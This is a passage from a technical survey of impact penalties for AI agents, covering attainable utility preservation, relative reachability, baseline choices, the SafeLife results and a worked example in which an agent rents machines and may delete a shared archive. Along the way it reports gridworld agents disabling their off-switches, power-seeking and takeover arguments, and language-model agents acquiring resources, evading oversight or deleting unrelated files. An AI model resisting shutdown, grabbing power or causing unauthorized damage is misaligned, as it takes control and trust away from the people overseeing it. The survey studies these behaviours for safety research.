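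The agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. The discount factor was 0.996 and the penalty weight was 0.67.

The experiment also tested several versions of AUP. The full version compares acting with not acting at the current step, which is called the stepwise inaction baseline. Other versions use the starting state as the baseline, or a world in which the agent never acted. The "losses only" version penalizes losses but not gains. The "model-free" version is the table-learning agent described above, while the other AUP agents plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Relative reachability, which also penalizes only losses, used the never-acted baseline.

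| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, model-free | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
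| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

With the starting-state baseline, the pallet's movement counts as a change, so the agent blocks it. With the never-acted baseline, the vase would have broken by now, so the agent incurs a penalty at every step while it stays intact. The agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt after rescuing it and collecting the reward. The two agents that penalize only losses disable the off-switch, as the argument about shutdown predicts. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports the same pattern from a separate test, in which the versions of AUP and relative reachability that penalized only decreases disabled the switch, while those that penalized differences did not.

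The model-free agent fails Correction even though it penalizes gains. Its no-op lasts only one step, after which it could still disable the switch. Because an agent pursuing almost any auxiliary goal would do that, $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ already includes the benefit of a disabled switch. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, Turner and colleagues put the penalty for disabling the switch at 1. If the comparison were with actually being shut down, the penalty would have been $1/(1-0.996) = 250$.

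The full version of AUP and the never-acted version avoid this with *rollouts*, which extend the comparison further into the future. They simulate taking the action and then doing nothing until the ninth step, and compare the result with doing nothing all along. The penalty is large because the agent is still running at the end of the first simulation but is off at the end of the second. The starting-state version also simulates the steps after the action, but it compares the result with the starting state, in which the agent can still disable the switch, so it fails Correction as the model-free agent does. A one-step comparison also understates gains in resources. Taking the key from its hook added almost nothing to the robot's penalty because a robot that waited could still take it. A designer who wanted the penalty to reflect everything the key opens would need a rollout too.

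Five random auxiliary goals were enough for good results in Options, evidently because wedging the crate reduces what the agent can achieve for many goals at once. If attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random goals to find one that rewarded leaving the crate alone. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never reached the goal cell, because reaching it ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent's net reward for finishing is $1-\lambda$.

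These worlds have only dozens of states, and none contains a resource that the agent can pick up. Correction is the only test in which an agent does better by holding on to power, so the evidence that AUP restrains acquisition covers only one kind of gain.

Stepwise inaction also has a problem that does not appear in the five worlds. In a case discussed on AXRP, an agent opens the door of a house to go to the shops, and wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door. Because the vase would break if the agent did nothing, closing the door changes what the agent can achieve, and AUP penalizes it. Turner added that rollouts make this worse, because the agent may be penalized once for opening the door and again for closing it. The baseline is also a poor fit when doing nothing is unsafe. If an agent driving a car does nothing, the car crashes, so every turn of the wheel that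 keeps the car on the road would count as a large change.

### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in a much larger world, SafeLife. This game is built on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. It earned nothing for sparing the green patterns scattered around it, which it could disrupt just by walking past. The side-effect score measured how much the final arrangement of green cells differed from what it would have been without the agent.

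SafeLife has billions of states, too many for an agent to learn Q-values for goals that assign each state its own random number. The researchers instead had the agent act randomly for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal. It spent the last 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The formula had no scale and used the average change across auxiliary goals, which with one goal is just the change.

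The table compares AUP with the same training algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green patterns | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

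An agent with a simpler penalty, for every cell that differed from its initial state, did better than an AUP agent on side effects in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the fourth task, where cells changed on their own, it usually earned no reward. AUP has the advantage when the environment changes on its own, and when the agent has to make changes that it can later undo.

The researchers then varied the final value of $\lambda$ on the first task. In this sweep the unpenalized agent scored 31.4 for reward and 4.25 for side effects.

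| Final λ | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent kept 98% of the reward with about half of the side effects, and with a weight of 5 it stopped moving. Adding auxiliary goals did not help, and with eight of them reward fell to 0.2. More goals had improved results in the gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues had no explanation for the difference.

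The SafeLife results are still good evidence that a designer can discourage damage without listing what might be damaged. They provide little evidence about acquisition, because the game has no tools, money or helpers for the agent to acquire. The researchers also tested each agent in the worlds it had trained in, and they noted that an agent can make serious mistakes before it has learned to avoid them.

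### What others have built on it

Turner's dissertation later recast the problem as a game between a person and an AI, in which the AI must act before the person tells it the goal. The AI's best strategy is to do well on average over the goals the person might have, which gives the auxiliary set a clearer meaning. Turner also acknowledges that the dissertation offers no method that reliably prevents an AI agent from seeking power.

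Two papers from 2026 use AUP as one part of a larger design. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* covers agents that have only a belief about the full state of the world. The penalty compares the auxiliary scores the agent expects after acting with those it would expect if it had done nothing. It ranks fourth of five objectives, below deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, and above the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that no amount of task reward can make up for a failure on a higher-ranked objective, whereas with an ordinary $\lambda$ a large enough reward can always outweigh the penalty. Nayebi proves that an agent maximizing this combination does not interfere with its off-switch, and that if it learns the objectives imperfectly, the probability of a violation has an upper bound that shrinks as the learning error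 shrinks.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the formula to language-model agents. Nobody can compute optimal Q-values for such an agent, so they replace each $Q_i$ with a score from an overseer, which might be a smaller model or a simple rule. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action, and $\lambda$ rises after harmful outcomes and falls after harmless ones. On a modified set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was trying to do harm. The method keeps AUP's formula, but the scores don't necessarily measure the agent's ability to achieve goals, so it would penalize an agent for gaining power only if some overseer's score responded to power.

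### The argument for penalizing power

By 2020 Turner had come to think that AUP's most important use was against power-seeking rather than broken vases. The argument runs as follows:

1. When an agent with a badly specified goal has reason to cause a catastrophe, this is usually because gaining power would help it achieve that goal.
2. An agent with no incentive to gain power therefore usually has no incentive to cause a catastrophe.
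3. A penalty on gains in power can remove that incentive.
4. So designers should penalize gains in power, which they can do without first specifying human values.

Turner calls the first premise the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*. It holds that an agent with the wrong goal does irreparable harm chiefly by taking energy, materials and time away from people, because those resources serve its goal. Human values are complicated, and a designer who leaves one out may get a terrible result, but people who still have those resources can usually repair a bad situation. The conjecture allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to hurt people.

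Critics replied that some of the most feared disasters, such as pandemics and accidental nuclear war, don't require anyone to take over the world. An AI that designs viruses in a laboratory could let one escape and kill millions without gaining anything. Thorstad's doubt that agents will pursue useful resources to the point of disempowering humanity also counts against the conjecture. The evidence from current systems is limited. *SysAdmin* (2026) put leading language models in charge of a simulated Linux system and looked for behaviour such as acquiring resources or evading oversight beyond what the task required. The estimated rate was between 0 and about 5% for each model, and other failures, such as gaming the task's specification, were more pronounced. These low rates measure how often current models seek power unprompted, so they don't refute a conjecture about agents that pursue a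 goal optimally.

Because the first premise is only usually true, so is the second. Removing the incentive to gain power leaves the escaped virus as likely as before. People also need to keep their ability to get what they want, and an agent can damage that ability without becoming more powerful. One critic doubted that limiting an agent's power would protect people's abilities unless the penalty was so heavy that the agent did nothing. The penalty would also restrict an agent with good goals, as Turner accepted. A designer could not ask such an agent to secure the world against other dangerous AI systems, because that would take a great deal of power.

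The third premise assumes that a trained agent will care about the penalty. On AXRP, Turner said that AUP does not address *inner alignment*, the problem of making a trained agent actually pursue the goal its designers trained it on. Turner also worried that even if the penalty worked perfectly, companies could choose how much impact to allow their AI systems, competition would push each of them to allow more, and one that allowed too much could do serious harm. The third premise also assumes that the penalty measures power correctly, which Turner tried to ensure by changing the formula.

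### Own-goal AUP

An agent's ability to stay switched on is a fair proxy for its power, because money, computers and allies all help it survive. But if staying switched on is the only auxiliary goal, a clever agent might build a machine that watches it and intervenes whenever it tries to survive for longer than it originally could. Its measured ability to survive would then stay the same however powerful it became. Turner's remedy, own-goal AUP, changes the penalty in four ways.

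The agent's task reward $R$ becomes the only auxiliary goal:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\bigl|\,Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|}{Q_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

An agent gains power to do better at its own goal, so a measure of how well it could do at that goal should be harder to game. Keeping this measure low would also limit the agent's gains, since the reward it can collect after penalties never exceeds what it could collect without them.

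But $Q_R(s,a)$ includes the reward for the current step, so the agent would incur a penalty just for doing its task. Turner removes that reward by comparing only the values of the states that follow. If $s_a$ is the state after the action and $s_\varnothing$ is the state after a no-op, the numerator becomes $|V_R(s_a) - V_R(s_\varnothing)|$, averaged over the possible next states if transitions are random.

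The denominator also has to change, because $Q_R(s,\varnothing)$ grows as the agent becomes more powerful, and dividing by it would penalize the most powerful agents least. Turner instead divides by $V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)$, the amount the agent loses by idling for one step. If this difference is zero, doing nothing is optimal, so the agent does nothing.

Finally, the penalty covers increases only. When an agent finishes a task, the reward is no longer there to be earned, and a penalty on decreases would discourage it from finishing. The result is

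$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\bigl(V_R(s_a) - V_R(s_\varnothing),\ 0\bigr)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Turner tested the new formula on the Correction gridworld. The original model-free agent disabled its off-switch and finished the level whenever $\lambda$ was 1 or less. With the new formula, the agent disabled the switch only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less. The new scale explains the improvement. A one-step comparison still produces a small difference, but the formula now divides it by another small difference.

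The parcel robot example shows a weakness in this penalty, since no value of $\lambda$ makes the robot walk round the building. In the lobby, $V_R$ is 9 and a no-op is worth 8.1. Taking the key leads to a state worth 10, so the penalty is $\lambda(10-9)/(9-8.1) = 1.11\lambda$. Delivering the parcel incurs no penalty, and neither does the first step of the walk, because it leaves the robot further from its reward than waiting would. But the second and third steps bring delivery closer, and each incurs a penalty of $1.11\lambda$. After discounting, the key route scores $9 - 1.11\lambda$ and the walk scores $7.29 - 1.9\lambda$. The robot therefore takes the key at any $\lambda$ below 8.1 and stands still at any $\lambda$ above it.

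Critics had predicted this in general terms, saying that the agent would either maximize its reward or do nothing, depending on $\lambda$. Almost any step towards a goal leaves an agent better placed to achieve it, so the formula does not reliably separate progress from power. The critics also thought the formula was a poor proxy for power and argued that it could not prevent side effects even in principle. For example, breaking a vase that has nothing to do with the task leaves $V_R$ unchanged. The virus-designing AI would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not for causing a pandemic. They also pointed out that Turner had tested the formula on only one gridworld.

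Turner agreed that own-goal AUP was the wrong tool for worlds like SafeLife, and described it as an attempt to deal with superintelligent agents. Such an agent would know that breaking vases gets it into trouble and would avoid breaking them while people had power over it, so power is the first thing to control. Turner conceded that the equations did not work as well as hoped, but maintained that the idea behind them made sense. For example, a manager can tell a worker to make plenty of paperclips this month without increasing the factory's capacity. One critic asked whether that would allow the worker to repair a broken machine, demand longer hours from the staff or switch to a better source of steel. Turner called these good questions and left them for later.

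## Relative reachability and penalties on changes to the world

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) depends on what an agent is able to do, so an agent can incur a large penalty before it has changed anything around it. An older approach penalizes changes to the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

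where $u$ scores the task, $R$ measures the AI's impact on the world, and $\mu$ is the penalty weight. They wanted $u$ to have an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach and $R$ to have none, so that a huge gain on the task could never make up for a huge impact.

To measure impact, they compare the actual world with one in which the AI never came on. The signal that switches on the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through, and let $V_w$ be a long list of features of a world $w$, such as the air pressures and stock prices mentioned earlier. One version of the penalty is

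$$R = \max_w \bigl|\,P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\,\bigr|.$$

The formula compares probabilities because small acts can have large effects that nobody could foresee. Suppose the AI serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter, who then swings a close election because of them. The AI could not have predicted this, so serving the breakfast hardly changes the probability of either result, and $R$ stays small.

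The list of features has to leave out anything that follows directly from switching on the AI, such as the electricity it consumes. It can include the whole county's electricity consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The effect of renting ten machines would probably be too small to distinguish as well. Armstrong and Levinstein chose broad and varied features to detect an AI that gains enough power to disturb many of them, so their penalty offers little protection against small-scale hoarding.

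They also saw that $\mu$ would be hard to set. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful, but a single step might take the AI from doing nothing to being dangerous. There may be no safe value, since news that the AI had acted could itself affect economic policy and the future of AI research. They propose exempting particular effects. For example, two AIs could each compute one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid. Each AI limits its impact only for the case where the other is off. The laser would then miss anyway, so giving the right coordinate counts as low impact. This stops working if the AIs can see that both are running.

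### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, made the idea concrete enough to test. They divide any such penalty into a baseline $s'_t$, which is the state used for comparison, and a deviation measure $d$, which expresses how far the actual state $s_t$ is from the baseline. The agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

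The simplest baseline is the starting state. In the sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent has to reach a goal square, and taking the sushi off the belt on the way takes no extra time. Once the person has eaten, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by removing the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

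The never-acted baseline avoids this, because the person would also have eaten if the agent had done nothing since the start. But it fails in the vase gridworld because of *offsetting*. As in the similar Offset world described earlier, the agent collects its reward for taking a vase off a belt and then puts the vase back to be destroyed.

The full version of AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline, under which taking the vase off the belt incurs one penalty, at the same moment as the reward, and putting it back gains nothing. But this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action. Designers therefore add the rollouts described in the previous section. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step,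 whereas Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted average over all later steps, so that harm counts however late it comes.

Even with rollouts, the agent has no reason to prevent harm it has already set in motion, as with the open door in the previous section. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gives the example of a car that accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. The car incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. With the never-acted baseline, the car does have a reason to brake, because the pedestrian would be unhurt if the car had never moved.

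Vika therefore suggests returning to the never-acted baseline and using the task reward to prevent unwanted offsetting. If the agent earned reward for as long as the vase stayed intact, it would lose reward by putting the vase back. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm. Many tasks also have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid being switched off, which is a serious drawback when the penalty is meant to limit power.

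Dangerous inaction, as in the earlier example of an agent that has to keep steering a car, can also hide harm. Under the stepwise baseline, that agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee inside the car, because doing nothing would have caused a crash that spilled it too. Overman and Bayati partly avoid this problem by using a cautious default action as the baseline, which might be deferring to a person.

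### Unreachability and relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues base their deviation measures on how easily the agent could get from one state to another. If a policy $\pi$ takes $N_\pi(x;y)$ steps to get from state $x$ to state $y$, then

$$\text{Reach}(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\bigr].$$

With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, distance makes no difference, so the measure responds only to changes the agent cannot reverse.

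The *unreachability* measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t) = 1 - \text{Reach}(s_t;s'_t).$$

If an agent breaks a vase that it cannot mend, it can no longer reach a baseline in which the vase is whole. The penalty is then 1, the maximum, so breaking another 99 vases does not increase it.

In the box gridworld, for example, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it will stay forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. After the longer route, the agent could push the box back, but it would then be standing on the wrong side of it, so the exact starting state is unreachable either way. Both routes therefore incur the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

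*Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability across all states $S$:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\bigl(\text{Reach}(s'_t;s) - \text{Reach}(s_t;s),\ 0\bigr).$$

Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it incurs a larger penalty than pushing it to the right.

A world that contains only two vases has four states, since each vase is either whole or broken. The agent can reach all four at the start. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ the relative reachability penalty is 2/4, or 1/2. If it breaks both, it can reach only one state, and the penalty is 3/4. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in both cases.

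With more vases, each breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the total penalty for breaking $k$ of them is $1 - 2^{-k}$. The first breakage adds 1/2 to the penalty and the tenth adds less than 1/1000. The penalty for breaking a hundred is only about twice the penalty for breaking one, so an agent that has already broken several has little reason to be careful with the rest.

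Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, but then someone has to supply the weights. A measure with no information about value can also lead an AI to choose the more harmful option. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen.

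### Testing every combination

Krakovna and colleagues trained tabular learning agents with each baseline and each deviation measure, including attainable utility. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table shows the discounted versions, in which attainable utility counts both increases and decreases.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise inaction |
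|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | fails box | fails vase and box | fails box |
| Relative reachability | fails sushi | fails vase | passes all three |
| Attainable utility | fails sushi | fails vase | passes all three |

Unreachability fails the box test with every baseline because it is insensitive to the size of a change, and a better baseline cannot make up for that. It passes the sushi test with the starting-state baseline, but *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* suggests it does so for the wrong reason. The starting state is out of reach whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and removing the sushi cannot lower it.

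Relative reachability without discounting also passes all three tests with the never-acted baseline, provided it counts only decreases in reachability. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it incurs no penalty and leaves the agent nothing to offset.

These results show each penalty at its best, because the researchers tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that produced the best behaviour, judged by a score hidden from the agents. A designer who doesn't know which side effects to look for cannot tune a penalty this way. Implementation details may also affect the results. In a separate off-switch test, none of the agents with a starting-state baseline disabled the switch, although the starting-state AUP agent in Turner and colleagues' experiment did.

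### Gains, losses and resources

Relative reachability and AUP are both cases of a more general *value-difference* measure:

$$d_{VD}(s_t;s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\bigl(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\bigr).$$

Here $x$ ranges over sources of value, $V_x(s)$ is how much of that value the agent could obtain from state $s$, and $w_x$ is a weight. For relative reachability, the sources are the states of the world, $V_x$ is the reachability of state $x$, and $f(d) = \max(d,0)$. For AUP, the sources are the auxiliary goals and $f(d) = |d|$. The sources and $f$ can be chosen independently, so a designer could build a relative reachability penalty that counts gains as well as losses, or an AUP penalty that counts only losses.

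The choice of $f$ determines whether the penalty applies to acquisition. The table shows the results of applying three choices of $f$ to the parcel robot's changes in storeroom value from the previous section, before any scaling. Access to the storeroom is the only auxiliary goal.

| Changes that count | Takes the key in time | Drops the key down the drain |
|---|---|---|
| Decreases only | 0 | 7.29 |
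| All changes | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| Increases only, as in own-goal AUP | 8.1 | 0 |

Under a decrease-only measure, an agent could rent every available machine and collect every password without penalty, whether or not it used them, as long as it could give them back. Acquisition incurs a penalty only when it uses something up. If a rental fee is non-refundable, for example, the agent may no longer be able to reach states in which the money is still in its account. The penalty then reflects the money spent but not the control gained. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that combines the stepwise inaction baseline with a penalty on negative effects only. Such a penalty makes sense for protecting vases, but it does not restrain acquisition.

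Leaving gains unpenalized also weakens the protection against damage. Naiff and Goel point out that a sufficiently powerful agent can make large changes and still keep its ability to achieve its goals. If an agent can rebuild a house, then the state in which the house is standing can still be reached after the agent knocks it down. Discounting would penalize the agent for the time rebuilding takes, but the penalty would shrink as the agent became faster at building.

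By contrast, relative reachability penalizes an agent for burning fuel that nobody can replace. Suppose a robot holds ten units and needs three for its task. With ten units, it can reach any fuel level from 0 to 10. Each unit it burns puts one of these 11 levels out of reach, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ the task incurs a penalty of 3/11, or about 0.27. Burning three units for no purpose would incur the same penalty. If the robot had acquired all ten units during the task, an unused-resource penalty would apply to the seven it kept, while relative reachability would penalize it for the three it burned.

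Krakovna and colleagues accept that some useful work will incur a penalty. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much someone wanted it. A penalty lets the agent break the eggs if the reward is large enough and still makes it walk round a vase when the detour loses little reward, but a single $\lambda$ has to produce both behaviours.

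### Preserving the ability to do later tasks

The closest experiment to the fuel example comes from a later version of the idea, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). Its premise is that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. The agent therefore gets a bonus for being able to complete a randomly chosen later task, which is to reach some state of the world. If that state is $n$ steps away, the bonus is proportional to $\gamma^n$.

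In this basic form, the bonus could encourage an agent to acquire tools, since any tool that brings more states within easy reach would increase the bonus. It also encourages the agent to interfere with people. For example, the agent could take away food that a person is about to eat so that later tasks involving the food remain possible.

To prevent this, the researchers compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. If the reference agent would need $n'$ steps, the bonus becomes proportional to $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$. The agent then earns nothing extra for being faster than the reference agent, so the bonus neither rewards nor penalizes acquisition beyond that point. When chance plays no part, this produces the same incentives as decrease-only relative reachability with the never-acted baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that it gives the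 agent no reason to interfere. The comparison is harder when chance is involved, because if a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should be compared with what would have happened on this particular occasion, which is hard to know outside a simulator.

They tested the method on the sushi and box worlds and on two puzzles in which the agent collects coins while pushing boxes out of its way. Each coin disappears when the agent collects it, so the agent cannot do the task without making irreversible changes. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode. "Reversibility" is a bonus for being able to return to the starting state.

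| Bonus | Sushi | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility agent loses its whole bonus when it takes the first coin, so it has no reason to be careful with the boxes. The future-tasks agent still has a bonus to lose, so it goes around the boxes. The exact method ran out of memory on the three-coin puzzle, and with the neural network that replaced it, about a third of the side effects remained. The researchers used the largest weight that still let the agent do its task, so these results show that a penalty on using things up doesn't have to prevent useful work when someone can tune it to the task.

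### Effects on other people and their files

Reachability measures can also miss harm to other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work. They measure a bystander's influence by how much the bystander's actions determine what happens next. In their gridworlds, an assistant learned to move boxes to increase one user's influence. Compared with a reference assistant, it reduced a bystander's influence in 27 to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. They argue that relative reachability could register no change here, because the same states may remain reachable even though the bystander has less influence over which one occurs.

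Recent research on language-model agents has concentrated on detecting side effects. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) covers coding agents that complete a harmless task but also do damage, such as deleting unrelated files. Users may overlook such damage because the task succeeded. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares an agent's changes with a record of what the user authorized, rather than with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and counts any change outside that record as collateral damage. Across 201 tasks and 11 models, agents caused such damage in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. By this definition, the agent that deletes part of the shared archive to make room for its output has caused collateral damage unless its user authorized the deletion, even if a backup exists.

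## What each penalty permits and forbids in the same task

The agent with the dataset can now meet each penalty in turn. The example is the author's own, and its numbers come from no experiment. A provider offers the agent up to ten machines, once, and if the agent doesn't take them now it never can. It can also save time by deleting the shared archive instead of finding other room for its output. Five plans are open to it:

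- **A:** rent four machines and use all four.
- **B:** rent ten and use four.
- **C:** rent ten and use all ten productively.
- **D:** rent ten, use four, and run make-work on the other six.
- **E:** rent four, use all four, and delete the archive.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) also needs auxiliary goals. In this example, the first is worth 10 plus the number of machines the agent holds, and the second is worth 10 while the archive exists and 0 otherwise.

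### The charges before λ

An agent that does nothing holds no machines and leaves the archive alone, so each goal is worth 10 and the AUP scale is 20. Renting four machines raises the first goal to 14, so the penalty is 4/20, or 0.2. Renting ten raises it to 20, so the penalty is 10/20, or 0.5. Plan E raises the first goal by 4 and lowers the second by 10. AUP adds the sizes of the two changes, so the penalty is 14/20, or 0.7.

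A decrease-only measure, here AUP with the gains left out, gives plan E a penalty of 10/20 and the other plans no penalty. The unused-resource penalty and the flat acquisition charge are each calculated by dividing the number of machines by ten.

| Plan | Unused-resource penalty | AUP | Decrease-only measure | Flat charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rent 4, use 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B: rent 10, use 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
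| C: rent 10, use 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| D: rent 10, use 4, make-work on 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| E: rent 4, use 4, delete archive | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A designer would choose a separate λ for each column, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The difference between 0.6 in one column and 0.5 in another is not.

### Where the columns disagree

Only plan B incurs an unused-resource penalty, but AUP penalizes B, C and D equally. All three leave the agent with the same ten machines, and AUP depends on what those machines could do next. Similarly, Thorstad explains that the final version of the formal definition of power leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, because power should reflect only the ability to shape future states. What the six extra machines are doing now therefore doesn't affect the agent's power under this definition.

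Each of the four penalties is the same for C and D. Telling useful work from make-work requires judging what the machines are computing, and none of the formulas has a term for that. But only the unused-resource penalty gives the agent a reason to prefer D to B, because keeping six machines busy lowers the penalty by $0.6\lambda$.

AUP and the flat charge both penalize C more than A. Whether that is a fault depends on what the designer wants. Someone waiting for the results might consider C the best of the five plans, in which case AUP penalizes good work. Someone worried about an agent controlling ten machines would want that penalty and would find the zero in the first column alarming.

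Over plans A to D, the AUP penalty is exactly half the flat penalty because every machine contributes equally to the first auxiliary goal. If that goal could use only four machines, the AUP penalty would be 0.2 for all four plans, and the extra six machines would add nothing to it. A need-based limit with an allowance of four machines would give penalties of 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0 across the five plans. It distinguishes A from C without penalizing A, but it assigns no penalty for the archive.

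The loss of the archive appears only in the AUP and decrease-only columns. The unused-resource penalty and the flat charge apply only to acquisitions, so neither penalizes deleting a file.

AUP also adds the sizes of gains and losses, so they don't cancel. If an agent rented ten machines and deleted the archive, it would gain 10 and lose 10. A measure of net change would be zero, while AUP's penalty would be 20/20, or 1. Krakovna and colleagues find the same weakness as in net change in a penalty on lost *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over the future state. If the agent takes the sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase there instead, its empowerment may not change, and the penalty would not count the broken vase.

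The AUP figures treat each plan as a single action. If the agent carries out plan E in two steps, the penalty for renting the machines is still 0.2, but the scale has grown to 24 by the time the agent deletes the archive, so the penalty for the deletion is 10/24, or 0.42. The total is 0.62 instead of 0.7. If the agent had ten machines, the penalty for the deletion would be only 10/30, or 0.33. So this scale penalizes the same damage less once the agent has become more powerful, which seems to me clearly the wrong way round.

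### Which plan the agent would choose

A charge matters only through what it makes the agent do. Suppose plans A, B and D earn a task reward of 10, since idle machines and make-work add nothing. Plan C earns 13 because the results arrive sooner, and plan E earns 11 because deleting the archive saves a little time. Doing nothing earns 0 and costs 0. The agent picks the plan with the highest reward after the penalty:

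| Charge | All five plans available | Only four machines can do useful work, so no plan C |
|---|---|---|
| Unused-resource penalty | C at every λ | E at every λ |
| AUP | C below 10, then A up to 50, then nothing | E below 2, then A up to 50, then nothing |
| Decrease-only measure | C at every λ | E below 2, then A |
| Flat charge | C below 3.3, then E up to 27.5, then nothing | E up to 27.5, then nothing |

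Once λ passes 3.3, the flat charge on ten machines outweighs their benefit, and the agent makes up part of the lost time by deleting the archive. The agent never chooses plan A, because it incurs the same flat charge as plan E and earns one point less. A penalty only on acquiring resources can push an agent towards damage whenever damage can substitute for resources.

The unused-resource penalty neither encourages nor discourages E. If plan C is unavailable, the agent deletes the archive however large λ is. A designer who relied on this penalty would have to protect the archive another way, such as by denying the agent permission to delete it.

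AUP is the only one of the four penalties that leads the agent to choose plan A when all five plans are available, and it does so only for λ between 10 and 50. It doesn't rule out deleting the archive at lower weights. If deletion saved enough time to earn 14 instead of 11, the agent would choose plan E for any λ below 5.

### An offer that stays open

If the agent can rent machines at any step, the unused-resource penalty for each plan stays the same, but the AUP penalty for renting almost disappears.

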